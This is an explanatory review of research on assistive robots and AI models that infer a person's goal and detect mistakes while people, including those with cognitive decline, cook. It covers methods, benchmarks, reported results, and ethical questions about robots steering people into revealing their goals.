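The helper hands over the plate, because the person will know where it goes. Once the person walks to the kitchen table and all the guesses agree, the value of putting the plate there rises to 6, so the helper puts it there instead.

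The last term also makes the helper tidy up. If the helper is three steps from the drawer and holding a fork that nobody needs, returning the fork subtracts 3 from its score for the walk but adds 5 for restoring the apartment. A version without this term made 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the apartment and was slightly slower.

### How much time the help saved

Puig and colleagues define speedup as the time the person takes alone divided by the time with help, minus 1. A helper that knew the goal achieved a speedup of 1.29, so the task went 2.29 times as fast. They use this as an upper bound, and it is the only exact speedup figure in the paper.

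On 100 tasks in two unfamiliar apartments, NOPA was faster than every other helper that did not know the goal. One of these always worked towards the single most likely goal, and it fell further behind NOPA when the network had only 300 training recordings. Another ignored the person's behaviour and took whatever actions would suit the most goals. It gave little speedup, so a helper cannot rely on generally useful actions alone.

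The simulated person followed the same built-in planner that NOPA used to predict them, which made prediction easier. So Puig and colleagues also had ten people control the character in 40 trials, working alone or with one of three helpers. The helpers ranked in the same order as they had with the simulated person, and NOPA's speedup did not differ significantly. This is encouraging, but the comparison used only ten tasks, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

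### Leaving people what they can do themselves

NOPA treats every saved step as a benefit, but *Smart Help* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that taking over tasks can damage a person's self-esteem and sense of self-sufficiency. Its helper estimates the person's goal and six physical abilities: how high they can reach, how much they can lift, and how well they can open, close, switch on and switch off objects.

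The helper learns by trial and error in simulated kitchens. It earns 20 points for completing a step towards the person's goal but loses 30 if the person could have done that step alone. Ignoring smaller penalties, helping raises its expected score only if the chance that the person could do the step alone is below two thirds. In one example, a person carries a potato to a microwave but cannot open the door. The helper opens it and leaves the rest to them, whereas a version trained without the 30-point penalty also switches the microwave off.

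Cao and colleagues got better results when they taught the helper to help before adding the penalty. The person and helper together then completed 48.3% of tasks. When the penalty applied from the start of training, they completed only 18.1%, probably because the helper learned to avoid helping. With a planner-based helper that knew the true goal, the rate was 59.3%.

Cao and colleagues also report that 49.8% of the full version's help was necessary, compared with 45.5% for a version trained for equally long without the penalty. These figures are hard to interpret because the published formula counts every failed task as zero, so the reported 49.8% should not be able to exceed the success rate of 48.3%.

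The test also left out every case in which the person could finish the task alone, so it cannot show whether the helper would hold back when no help is needed. The people were simulated, and the 30-point penalty for unwanted help is a guess at how much it would bother a person.

### Spending effort to learn the goal

NOPA and Smart Help learn about the person while they help. In active goal recognition, the observer also chooses actions for the information they provide, such as walking to the doorway to see what someone is doing. *Active Goal Recognition* (Amato and Baisero, 2019) formulates this as a POMDP whose hidden state includes the person's goal. Its example is a robot that must clean a bathroom and fetch food, but also open the right door when a disabled person wants to leave.

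The idea was tested in a simulated corridor with 21 doors. The target, a simulated walker, heads for one of the doors and waits there. At each step, the observer can either work, which earns 10 points, or look at the target, which loses 2 points and uses up the step. Opening the correct door while the target is there earns 100 points, and a mistake loses 100.

| Observer | Average score, corridor | Average score, map of a room |
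|---|---|---|
| Sees the target at all times for free | 223.1 | 104.6 |
| Balances work and observation | 205.3 | 102.8 |
| Only works | 157.1 | 72.5 |
| Only helps the target | 68.1 | 53.3 |

The observer's best policy is to work for the first few steps, look once, and go back to work if the target is still walking. An early look reveals little because the target could still be heading to many doors. If the target starts in the middle of the corridor, a look after ten steps always identifies the door. With a few well-timed looks, the observer scored 92% of what it would have scored if it could watch constantly without penalty.

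Amato and Baisero had to choose the rewards by hand, and their solver could not handle problems much larger than about 6,000 states. In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025) study an observer whose only task is to identify the goal. Its reward is the sum of the squared probabilities it assigns to the goals, $\sum_g b(g)^2$. The reward is 0.5 when two goals are equally likely and 0.82 when their probabilities are 90% and 10%, so the observer seeks evidence that favours one goal over the others.

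The observer keeps a joint belief about the person's position and goal, and updates it with the POMDP rule given earlier, accounting for what it can see from where it stands. This lets it learn from *not* seeing the person. Suppose it watches a spot that 80% of people going to the fridge pass, but only 10% of those going to the sink. If nobody passes, the probability that the person is going to the fridge falls from 50% to 18%. The observer would learn nothing about the goal from watching a spot that everyone passes, however often it saw someone there.

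Zhang and colleagues tested the method on grids with three possible goals, using 50 tasks for each row below. The observer could see only a small area in front of it. The table gives the share of tasks in which the observer assigned the true goal more than 50% probability by the time the person arrived.

| Grid and starting distance | Search, then follow | Go to the person's likeliest position | Plan ahead with tree search |
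|---|---|---|---|
| Small, near | 66% | 82% | 82% |
| Small, medium | 46% | 76% | 70% |
| Small, far | 34% | 68% | 66% |
| Large, near | 54% | 80% | 86% |
| Large, medium | 24% | 70% | 60% |
| Large, far | 16% | 60% | 30% |

The first method learns only from sightings, and the other two use the joint belief. When Zhang and colleagues applied both kinds of inference to the same observations, the joint belief did better in every setting. More elaborate planning helped much less than using the joint belief. On the large grids, the tree search looked only about four steps ahead, which is often too few to find someone far away.

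The simulated person does not react to the observer, but a real person may well change what they are doing if a robot keeps following them around the house to get a better view.

### Planning around perception errors

In *Uncertainty-Resilient Active Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants*, Saborío, Vinci and colleagues (2025) implement active goal recognition on a physical robot. A worker builds one of two types of insect hotel, a small wooden shelter, from coloured parts. Overhead cameras detect which parts are available and which are already in place. The robot must work out which hotel the worker is building and bring the missing parts.

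The planner treats both the camera readings and the robot's own actions as uncertain. If a part seems to be missing or a grasp fails, the robot can look again before deciding what to do. It loses 0.5 points for another look and 10 for bringing a part without enough information, so it tends to bring parts common to both hotels first. In simulations of a smaller hotel, the robot consistently completed the task even with very inaccurate sensors, though it scored higher with better ones.

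The system ran on the real robot, but the reported results come from simulation. In one scenario, the worker completed all 20 hotels. Each took 344 seconds on average, and the worker spent 227 of those seconds waiting for parts. The robot moved slowly for safety, and planning also took time. A cook would probably not accept spending two thirds of the time waiting for ingredients.

When the robot could not tell which hotel the worker wanted, it brought a part for one type and watched whether the worker used it. If the worker did not, it brought a part for the other type. Offering a part this way works much like asking a question, and the worker can decline by ignoring the part.

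### Steering people towards revealing choices

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) make this kind of probing systematic in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*. They define a critical decision point as a situation in which people with different goals would do different things next. The robot tries to create such situations early.

Suppose that a person and a robot have collected most of the vegetables for either a salad or a stew. If the robot puts the vegetables in a bowl or a pan, it may choose the wrong dish, so it fetches the last ingredients, which both dishes need. As with the same team's robot for people who change recipes, the person cannot repeat the shared steps that the robot has done. They also cannot skip a turn, so they have to put the kale in the bowl or the pan, and their choice reveals the dish.

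The robot chooses each step by looking up to four turns ahead. It favours steps that many recipes share and that lead to situations where the person's next action would change its estimate of which recipe the person is making. A neural network trained on 300,000 sequences of cooking steps supplies the probability of each recipe.

In simulations with 30 recipes, a meal took 18.7 steps if nobody wasted any. The table shows how many extra steps each method needed on average.

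| How the robot chooses its steps | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Shared steps and revealing choices | 0.70 |
| Largest expected gain in information | 7.02 |
| Revealing choices, ignoring earlier actions | 9.46 |
| Most likely recipe, without steering | 11.0 |

The full method usually stopped making wrong guesses about halfway through preparing the meal. Both parts were necessary. A robot that only took steps shared by many recipes predicted the recipe well but wasted steps. One that only tried to change its belief about the recipe wasted fewer steps but predicted poorly.

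In two trials with a real robot, one of the researchers played the cook. The method needed one extra step for a smoothie and three for a parfait, compared with seven to ten for the other methods. The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds, and the robot knew every recipe in advance.

### Whether steering is acceptable in care

When a robot steers someone only by fetching kale, the person still chooses the dish, and the robot's step is useful whichever they choose. But the same method can also work against the person. Ghose and colleagues used it in a game of hide-and-seek, where the robot showed itself so that the hider would dodge towards a revealing spot, then moved out of sight to watch where they went. In real-world trials it caught the hider in 27 steps on average, compared with 51 for a robot that closed in whenever it saw them. Someone in care may also have a goal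 they would rather keep private, such as going out alone or pouring a drink.

The method also conflicts with the aim of Smart Help. A steering robot takes over routine steps, such as filling a pan with water, and leaves the person the steps that distinguish one dish from another. The routine steps may be the ones a person with dementia can still do and wants to do, while the distinctive ones require remembering the recipe. If the person puts the kale in the wrong container, a robot that assumes people make no mistakes will infer the wrong dish and start helping with it.

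A reasonable rule would allow steering only when the person would want the step anyway and knows that the robot works this way. It would exclude withholding needed help or moving things out of reach to see what someone does. But a person with dementia may agree to the arrangement and later forget it, so a carer would need to check whether they still seem comfortable with it.

In many cases the robot could ask what the person is making. Ghose and colleagues justify inference from actions partly by noting that people cannot always talk to a robot, but in the trials with the real robot, the cook described each action aloud so that the robot could follow it. Someone who can say they are pouring yogurt into a glass can probably also say they are making a parfait.

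### Combining a request with what the person does

People may still answer vaguely, or want something that is not on the robot's list. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe a robot that starts from a request such as "I want a sweet, healthy breakfast". A language model suggests dishes that fit the request and the person's actions so far, and updates them after each new action. If the person fetches oats and fruit, the model might suggest fruit oatmeal and a fruit parfait.

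D4GR, described earlier, asks what the person has just done. This robot asks about the goal, for example whether the dish should be warm or chilled. It asks when

$$-\sum_g p(g)\log p(g) > C(t)\log n$$

The left side is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the goal, and $n$ is the number of plausible goals. The penalty for interrupting, $C(t)$, is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. Suppose it is 0.6 now and will eventually fall to 0.3. If two dishes have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the robot asks immediately. At 90% and 10%, it waits until the penalty falls below 0.47.

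The robot chooses a question by estimating how much the answer would reduce its uncertainty, but it treats every possible answer as equally likely. If two kinds of oatmeal have a probability of 45% each and a chilled parfait has 10%, then "warm or chilled?" will probably get the answer "warm", which leaves both kinds of oatmeal possible. The robot would rate this question as almost twice as informative as it is. Even so, in cooking tests the robot made significantly fewer mistakes than methods that used only language or only actions.

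### Help that never interrupts

In *Assistance Without Interruption* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the robot may not ask the person questions. It must help in the background without changing the person's plan, for instance by bringing a bin while someone peels an apple. The paper's benchmark, NIABench, has 2,000 training episodes and seven test tasks, such as cutting a tomato, making toast and getting ready for bed. Annotators marked the best moment to help and the best action.

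The robot receives the person's complete plan as text, so it doesn't need to infer the goal. A program first selects the 20 robot actions whose descriptions best match the plan. It then scores every combination of action and moment and chooses the one with the highest score.

| Method | Simulator steps saved | Tasks completed | Correct choice of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' program | 29.4 | 95.0% | 81.3% |
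| Best GPT-4 method | 20.1 | 91.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4 alone | 9.9 | 83.1% | 44.7% |

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results are weak evidence of how current language models would do. The failures are more informative because they show that a robot's help can get in someone's way even when the robot says nothing. The scripted person could presumably complete every task alone, in which case unsuitable help caused about one task in twenty to fail with the best program and one in six with GPT-4.

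None of the three measures counts interruptions. The robot follows a rule against blocking the person, and the person is a script that continues regardless of what the robot does. A real cook might stop to watch the robot, step around it or wonder why it has brought a bin. A strict ban on interrupting would also stop the robot from warning someone who is about to walk into spilled oil.

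## Spotting errors while people cook

Sometimes an assistant knows what a person is making and only has to detect when they make a mistake. A cook may add oats before the water boils, forget the milk or walk away from a lit burner. A camera can show much more of what the cook does than the sensors in the Bristol kitchen could. Vision-language models, which learn from images or video together with text, can recognise pots and oats without a sensor on each object.

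*CHEF-VL* (Wang, Gao and Lynch, 2025) describes a system that uses two such models to follow people making oatmeal. It looks for sequencing errors, meaning steps they leave out or do in the wrong order.

### More than 100 people making oatmeal

Over two years, a team at Washington University in St. Louis recorded more than 100 people with and without subjective cognitive decline as they cooked. People with this condition report that their own memory or thinking has worsened. About 11% of Americans over 45 report this, according to WashU's *AI ‘CHEF’ could help those with cognitive declines complete home tasks*. The team took the cooking task from a standard clinical test that also covers making a phone call, paying bills and taking medication.

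Participants received step-by-step instructions to gather the ingredients, boil water, add the oats, cook them for two minutes, stir, serve, and return the dishes to the sink. An overhead camera recorded the participants. Occupational therapy students watched and gave a cue when someone made an error or something became unsafe, such as water boiling over. The therapists also labelled the errors so that the team could check the program's results.

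Wang (2026), in *Smart Kitchen*, calls this dataset Oatmeal107. Its errors occurred naturally, whereas people in many other cooking datasets made mistakes on purpose. But once a student had given a cue, nobody could tell whether the participant would have noticed the mistake a few seconds later. This makes it harder to estimate from the recordings how often people catch their own mistakes, and an assistant needs that estimate to decide whether to wait.

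### Checking actions against the state of the pot

The first of CHEF-VL's models recognises what the person is doing, using only the video so far. The second tracks important facts about the kitchen. A component called the Action-State Merger combines their outputs to smooth out noise and correct the first model's recognition errors.

A hypothetical example shows why this could help. From above, pouring water and pouring oats both look like a hand tipping a cup over a pot. Suppose the action model gives oats a probability of 55% and water 45%. The state model then classifies the pot as containing only water. If that classification is ten times as likely after someone pours water as after they pour oats, Bayes' rule raises the probability of water to 89%.

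The program then compares the person's actions with the instructions. It can detect a step done out of order fairly easily, such as adding the oats before the water has boiled. A skipped step is harder to detect because nothing happens when the person skips it. The program can detect it only when the person goes on to a later step or too much time has passed.

Correcting the action model's labels can also hide real mistakes. A program that assumes people usually follow the recipe might relabel someone's early pouring of oats as pouring water and miss the error. Evidence from the pot is safer because it does not depend on what the person was supposed to do.

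*OSCAR* (2025), which describes a system for blind and low-vision cooks, provides separate evidence that tracking objects helps. It reports tests on 173 instructional videos with CLIP and SigLIP, two models that match images to text. When the system also tracked the state of the food and utensils, CLIP's accuracy at identifying the current recipe step rose from 41.7% to 68.0%, and SigLIP's from 62.2% to 82.8%. Part of the gain may have come from another addition, a method that accounts for the order of steps.

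The same project's *Exploring Object Status Recognition for Recipe Progress Tracking in Non-Visual Cooking* (2025) found that accuracy fell when the camera showed the whole kitchen, when different steps looked alike and when steam blurred the picture. Steam could be a particular problem for a camera above a boiling pot.

Wang and colleagues report that CHEF-VL improved action recognition and the detection of sequencing errors. The results are encouraging for a test on natural mistakes, but the test covered one dish in one kitchen. Lisa Tabor Connor, the occupational therapist who led the data collection, told the university that the model needs more work before people can use it in the real world.

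At home, the program would also need to know how each person likes to cook. *Assessing the cognitive decline of people in the spectrum of AD* studied healthy people and people with cognitive decline in a smart home. Participants received written steps but tended to do the tasks in a more intuitive way. Someone who has made oatmeal for forty years may always put the oats in cold water by choice, even though that is an error under CHEF-VL's instructions.

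### Burnt fingers and bad oatmeal

In *Class Acts*, Shaffer gives two examples of mistakes the system might watch for: forgetting to turn off the stove and skipping a key ingredient. Only the first is dangerous. The table sorts some possible mistakes in making oatmeal by likely consequences.

| Mistake | Likely consequence | What the program has to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the oats too early | Different texture | Two actions in the wrong order |
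| Forgetting the oats | No meal | A missing action |
| Leaving the dishes on the table | A little mess | A missing action |
| Letting the water boil over | Scalds, or a gas flame going out | A change in the pot while nobody touches it |
| Leaving the burner on | Burns or fire | A burner still on after the person has finished |

Both dangerous mistakes can develop while the person does nothing. Someone could do every step in the right order and still let the pot boil over, and a program that checked only the order of actions would miss the problem. For safety, the model that tracks the state of the kitchen may therefore matter more than the one that recognises actions.

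Wang told Shaffer that the team plans to add spoken cues through smart speakers, which might say "You forgot something" or warn of a danger. The vague cue would suit a missing ingredient because it gives the person a chance to remember, but a warning about a burner that is on needs to be specific.

Researchers were already separating serious mistakes from minor ones a decade earlier. In *Fine-grained Recognition of Abnormal Behaviors for Early Detection of Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2015), actors reproduced a day in the lives of 7 healthy older people and 14 with early symptoms of mild cognitive impairment. The healthy characters could make minor mistakes but never critical ones. This made false alarms easy to count, but the recordings could not be used to test how a program responds to a healthy person who leaves the stove on.

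### Forgotten items and wrong cupboards

In *Towards Personalized Assistive Systems*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Tecson (2025) studied older adults preparing meals at two independent-living facilities. Common errors included forgetting items and going to places unrelated to the meal.

Tecson's system uses a large language model in two ways. First, it predicts the person's next action. One version gives the model only that person's earlier actions, and another adds sequences from other people. On datasets for two meals, these methods outperformed the baseline models by up to 33.8%. This is the best of several comparisons, and it could be a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. If a baseline were right half the time, a relative gain of 33.8% would mean 67% accuracy, while a gain of 33.8 percentage points would mean 84%.

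The second method uses a language model to reason about whether the person has made a mistake and needs help. Tecson developed it from the errors seen at the two facilities and tested it on synthetic and real data. According to the thesis, the method performed strongly at identifying when people may need help.

A model can predict what someone will do without identifying what they need. If a person forgets their spoon at three breakfasts out of four, a model trained on their past behaviour will predict that they will sit down without one, so an alarm that responds only to surprising actions will stay silent. Examples from other people would show that most fetch a spoon, but could also make a harmless habit, such as eating oatmeal from a mug, look like a mistake.

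A visit to the wrong cupboard is just as ambiguous. The person may have forgotten where the bowls are, in which case a prompt would help. But they may be putting away something unrelated to the meal, and a prompt would then be a nuisance.

### What people with mild cognitive impairment wanted

People with mild cognitive impairment have a measurable decline in memory or thinking but can still manage most of daily life. In *Insights from Designing Context-Aware Meal Preparation Assistance for Older Adults*, Chan, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed kitchen assistance with these people and their care partners, and found that help has to fit the person's routine, what is happening at that moment and the wider situation at home.

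A program that compares actions with a fixed recipe covers only what is happening at that moment, so it does not account for the person always cooking oats in milk, or for their partner coming in and taking over the stove. The care partner's role also matters for the design, because an assistant that sends every reminder to the person with the impairment may disrupt how the couple already share the work.

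Some systems leave the person much less freedom. In *Vision AI-Based Gamified Cognitive Prosthesis for Executive Function*, people with dementia boiled an egg in six steps, first alone and then with a device that watched them. The device made them repeat any incorrect step before they could go on. Each step was worth up to two points. Because everyone did the task alone first, a higher score with the device could be partly due to practice. Repeating a step cannot undo some mistakes, such as overcooking the egg.

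### Mistakes made on purpose

Natural errors are slow to collect, so researchers often ask people to make mistakes on purpose. For *CaptainCook4D*, Peddi, Arya and colleagues (2023) had eight people cook 24 recipes in ten real kitchens while wearing head-mounted cameras. The 384 recordings total 94.5 hours and include both correct and faulty attempts.

For each recipe, the team drew a task graph, in which an arrow from one step to another means the first must come before the second. For example, a cook making cucumber raita has to peel the cucumber before chopping it, but can whisk the yogurt at any point. These three steps have six possible orders, of which three are correct. A program that accepted only the order printed in the recipe would flag the other two correct orders as errors.

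Participants could choose among three ways of making mistakes:

- improvise while cooking and write down the errors afterwards
- follow a prepared script with missing or reordered steps
- write their own faulty version of the recipe and follow it on a tablet

The person who made each recording then marked when each step began and ended and labelled any errors, and a second person checked the labels. The seven error categories are preparation (such as using the wrong ingredient), measurement, technique, timing, temperature, missing steps and wrong order. They describe how the cook departed from the recipe. There is no separate label for danger, so setting a burner too high is a temperature error whether it dries out a pancake or sets oil on fire.

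Staged errors are useful for testing whether a program can recognise a missing step or a wrong ingredient, but they leave out much of what an assistant would face. A person who skips a step on purpose does not hesitate, search the cupboards or look confused, so the recordings lack the signs that might reveal a real lapse. Researchers also decide how often the errors occur, so their frequency cannot be used to estimate how often a home assistant would give a false alarm. The recordings also leave out dangerous errors, such as leaving hot oil unattended until it catches fire, because researchers cannot responsibly ask participants to make them.

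Some of the errors in *CaptainCook4D* were unintentional, because the participants had little cooking experience. One participant forgot to peel the cucumber while making cucumber raita with three deliberate errors. Such accidents are probably closer to what an assistant would see, though the participant was also occupied with the unusual task of making errors on purpose.

Datasets also define errors differently. *EgoOops* (Haneji, 2025) counts pausing a step and returning to it after doing others as an error. By that definition, someone who washes their hands while the kettle heats could be making a mistake. *Egocentric Procedural ERror (EgoPER) Dataset* (Lee, Lu and colleagues) includes corrections among its five error types, but someone already correcting a mistake may not need an interruption. In a doctoral thesis, Loginova names inconsistent error categories and scarce, staged data as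 obstacles to progress.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection* (2026), Loginova gives a vision-language model a video of a whole cooking task and asks it to divide the video into actions, mark the errors, list missing steps and give an overall verdict. Detecting mistakes after the task is over is easier than detecting them in time to help, because any step that has not appeared by the end of the video is certainly missing. An assistant watching live cannot be sure whether the person has forgotten a step or is about to do it.

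### Mistakes with a scripted recovery

An assistant that detects a mistake in time also has to tell the person how to recover. *Plan, Watch, Recover* (Kundu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) presents EgoProactive, a dataset from Meta that includes advice on recovering. It contains 700 videos of cooking, crafts and other practical tasks, which participants recorded with camera glasses in their own surroundings. In the videos with errors, the person starts correctly, makes a scripted mistake, fixes it and finishes correctly. The mistakes are missing steps, steps in the wrong order and substitutions.

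Kundu and colleagues' system also has two parts. A planner writes a list of steps and describes what the camera should show during the current step and once it is complete. An interaction model watches the video and decides twice a second whether to speak. Whenever it speaks, the planner updates the list, either moving on to the next step or adding a way to recover from a mistake. If the interaction model misses a mistake, the planner does not run and the list stays wrong.

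The timing score combines two F1 scores, one for speaking and one for staying silent:

$$\text{timing score} = \sqrt{F1_{\text{speak}} \times F1_{\text{silent}}}$$

A system that scores 0.8 for speaking and 0.2 for silence gets 0.4, and one that always speaks or never speaks gets 0. A second measure, the Proactive Quality Score, also depends on the quality of the advice. Staying silent at the right time earns 1 point. Speaking at the right time earns between 0 and 1, depending on how another language model rates the advice. Any wrong decision earns 0, and the final score is the average of these points.

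The table shows the results on EgoProactive, which Kundu and colleagues did not use for training. The first row is calculated from the dataset's published counts, which show that silence is the correct response at 4,583 of the 9,935 test moments.

| System | Timing score | Quality score | Mistakes detected | Recovery advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never speaks | 0 | 0.46 | 0% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.38 | 69.2% | 3.12 |
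| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 72.1% | 2.84 |
| Meta's system, based on Qwen3.6 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 64.9% | 2.26 |
| Meta's system, based on Llama 4 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 78.7% | 2.72 |
| Llama 4 version with a correct plan | 0.91 | 0.95 | 99.6% | 4.82 |

No system that had to work without a correct plan earned a higher quality score than a system that never speaks. Like the average in *MindHelper*, the quality score makes a silent system look better than it is, so it makes sense only alongside the timing score. Meta's two versions averaged timing scores of 0.83 and 0.76 across the study's six datasets, compared with 0.51 for the best untrained model. The Llama 4 version lost its advantage on EgoProactive, where it matched Claude.

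Kundu and colleagues attribute the gap between the last two rows to errors in the planner's list of steps. A better planner would probably help, but perhaps less than the bottom row suggests. EgoProactive takes its correct plans from the participants' scripts, which also specify the mistakes and how to fix them. A planner in a real kitchen would not know in advance which mistake someone would make.

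A plan can even make mistakes harder to detect. Claude's detection rate fell from 72.1% to 28.4% when it received a model-generated plan. Kundu and colleagues think the plan made Claude more likely to stay silent. GPT-5.2 detected 99.2% of mistakes without a plan, but only because it interrupted almost constantly.

The assistant should speak at more than half of EgoProactive's test moments, a far higher share than in ordinary cooking. A system that decides twice a second whether to speak, and wrongly speaks 1% of the time, would interrupt needlessly about once a minute.

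### Knowing when a step is finished

An instruction can also come a few seconds too early or too late. In *Great! The Next Step Is*, Andrist, Bohus and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can detect when someone is ready for the next instruction. They used recordings of people wearing a mixed-reality headset while doing tasks such as making drinks, notebooks and badges. The assistant in the recordings waited for people to ask for each new step, so the researchers could calculate how much time a more proactive one would have saved.

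Like CHEF-VL, the study considers the state of objects as well as what people do. Two of the researchers marked the periods when everything was as it should be at the end of a step. If a model's first "yes" falls within such a period, the assistant speaks at a suitable time, and its score is

$$\text{time saved} = \frac{\text{end of step} - \text{moment the assistant speaks}}{\text{end of step} - \text{moment the objects are first correct}}$$

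Suppose the objects reach the correct state 10 seconds before the person asks for the next step. An assistant that speaks 1.5 seconds into that period saves 8.5 seconds, or 85% of the time it could have saved. If it speaks before the step is complete, or after the person has undone it, the researchers count a false positive. The table gives results for 1,179 steps.

| Method | False positives | Possible time saved |
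|---|---|---|
| Wait as long as an expert took | 39.6% | 35.8% |
| Wait 10 seconds longer than the expert | 18.7% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4, one image each second | 20.4% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video each second | 47.9% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing when to check again | 11.0% | 31.9% |

Gemini with video had the highest accuracy on individual checks, at 82.6%, yet nearly half of the steps ended in a false positive. A single wrong "yes" makes the assistant speak too soon, even if all later answers are correct. Waiting for two or three "yes" answers in a row can reduce these errors, but it also makes the assistant speak later.

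In the last row, Gemini estimated how long a step would take, waited that long and then checked whether the person needed more time. This gave the best balance, but an 11% error rate is still high. If errors were independent, someone making oatmeal in seven steps would have a 56% chance of getting at least one instruction at the wrong time.

The two studies judge interruptions differently:

| What the assistant does | Kundu and colleagues' quality score | Andrist and colleagues' measures |
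|---|---|---|
| Speaks at the right time | Up to 1, depending on the advice | Most or all of the possible time saved |
| Speaks a little late | 0 for the moment it missed | Part of the possible time saved |
| Speaks too early | 0 | False positive |
| Interrupts someone who is still working | 0 | False positive |
| Never speaks | 1 when silence is right, otherwise 0 | No time saved and no false positives |

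Andrist and colleagues' measures are better at showing the effects of a delay, while Kundu and colleagues' score also covers the advice itself. Neither gives extra weight to dangerous mistakes. A warning that comes five seconds late may come after the pot has boiled over, which is worse than the five seconds wasted by an equally late instruction.

Saving time may also be the wrong aim for people with cognitive decline, who may need the pauses to work out the next step themselves. The annotators sometimes had to assume that a step was complete when the person stopped, for instance when they could not see whether the mint in a drink was crushed enough. This is reasonable for most people, but someone with memory problems may stop because they have lost track.

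Andrist and colleagues worked only with recordings, did not count the time models took to respond, and left out slower reasoning models. They argue that false positives should become rarer before anyone tests such an assistant on live users.

A project at KTH, a university in Stockholm, developed a cooking companion and concluded that language models could not yet reliably detect from live video when someone had finished a cooking step. A good conversation could hide this weakness. Everyone who tried a chatty version thought it was smart and aware of their actions, while two of the three people who tried a version that only gave instructions saw it as a simple timer. The groups were tiny, but people who believe an assistant is watching the stove may stop watching it themselves.

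## How well language and vision models recognise goals and hazards

CHEF-VL is given the recipe and only has to detect departures from it. Usually nobody tells an assistant what a person is making, so it has to infer the goal before it can judge whether a step is a mistake. Large language models might infer the goal without a planner or a plan library, because their training text covers so many household activities.

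*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on standard goal recognition problems. The models received no worked examples or extra training ("zero-shot"). Each prompt contained the planning model, the initial state, the candidate goals and the observed actions. The language model had to give every goal a probability, list the most probable goal or goals, and then explain its answer.

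The problems came from four domains:

- **Blocks World:** someone stacks lettered blocks into one of about 20 possible towers.
- **Campus:** plans are short and there are only two candidate goals.
- **Driverlog:** drivers and trucks deliver packages, with about seven candidate goals.
- **Dock-Worker Robots:** there are again about seven goals, but a full plan has about 52 actions.

The baseline was the landmark recogniser described earlier, which scores each goal by the share of its landmarks already achieved. GPT-OSS and Qwen 3.5 are small models with public weights, and the other two are commercial.

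| Recogniser | Accuracy, 10% of actions visible | Accuracy, 100% visible | Goals returned, 10% | Goals returned, 100% | Precision, 10% | Precision, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8% | 98.8% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 39.4% | 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS | 67.3% | 96.9% | 4.9 | 1.3 | 27.6% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% | 4.6 | 1.3 | 14.9% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% | 4.1 | 1.8 | 16.4% | 32.1% |
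| Qwen 3.5 | 3.0% | 24.5% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.0% | 23.9% |

### Why accuracy misleads

An answer counts as accurate if the true goal is among the goals returned, as in Ramírez and Geffner's kitchen tests. Precision here is the chance that a robot would be right if it picked one of the returned goals at random, which is $1/k$ if the true goal is among the $k$ goals returned and 0 otherwise.

With 10% of the actions visible, GPT-OSS has much higher accuracy than the landmark recogniser, but it returns nearly five goals at a time. A robot that had to choose one of the returned goals would be right 28% of the time with GPT-OSS and 39% with the landmark recogniser. With every action visible, both usually return a single goal, and GPT-OSS is slightly more accurate.

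A model's accuracy can fall while its precision improves. When the share of visible actions rose from 10% to 30%, GPT-5.4's accuracy dropped from 47% to 37%, but its precision rose from 15% to 22% as it returned an average of two goals instead of 4.6. GPT-4o's accuracy also dropped, from 44% to 32%, and recovered to its starting level only when every action was visible.

On Dock-Worker Robots, the hardest domain, some results are no better than guessing. With about seven candidate goals, a random choice would be right about 14% of the time. GPT-4o's precision was 13% even with the whole plan visible, and GPT-5.4's was 9% with a tenth of the actions visible.

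### Reasoning failures and a missing instruction

GPT-4o's explanations often contradicted its scores. In one Blocks World problem, it wrote that no candidate goal included the block the person had just put down, although several did. GPT-5.4 reasoned better about missing steps but tended to settle on one goal too early. In one case, it narrowed the list to four candidates, including the right one, then chose a wrong one. In another, it was given every action but still got the final stack of ten blocks wrong.

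GPT-OSS usually worked out what would be true after the observed actions and chose the goal that matched best. This method fails when the person is only halfway through the task. In a kitchen, an observer reasoning this way might conclude that someone who has just filled a pot wants a pot of water.

Qwen 3.5 often returned nothing. It got every Campus problem right when 70% of the actions were visible but none right when 100% were visible, so its low scores are probably due more to failing to produce a usable answer than to failing to recognise goals.

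The explanations are weak evidence of how the models reached their answers, because the prompt asked for the scores first. Gusmão and colleagues chose this order so that the explanation could not influence the scores. But the order doesn't control how much a model reasons before it begins its answer. GPT-OSS produced between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o. Most of the GPT-OSS output must have been reasoning before the scores. That may be why GPT-OSS, a small model, beat GPT-5.4, which might do much better if it also reasoned at length.

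The prompt also described the observations as a list of executed actions, without mentioning that some could be missing. When earlier steps are missing, the actions that depend on them appear impossible. GPT-OSS ignored this in one problem and gave every goal the same score in another, while Qwen 3.5 sometimes declared the sequence impossible and stopped. Adding a sentence about missing actions to the prompt might have prevented some of these failures.

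The models also tended to overlook goals in the middle of the list of candidates, and GPT-4o favoured the first one. An assistant could reduce this order bias by shuffling the list several times and averaging the answers, but it would take longer to respond.

The study appeared in May 2026, and no one seems to have published a rerun of its test on newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon. The four domains also give language models little chance to use what they know about people. In Blocks World, the towers spell words such as RAW and CASH, and common sense does not reveal which word someone has in mind. Common sense is more useful in a kitchen, where someone who takes out eggs, flour and milk is more likely to be making pancakes than soup.

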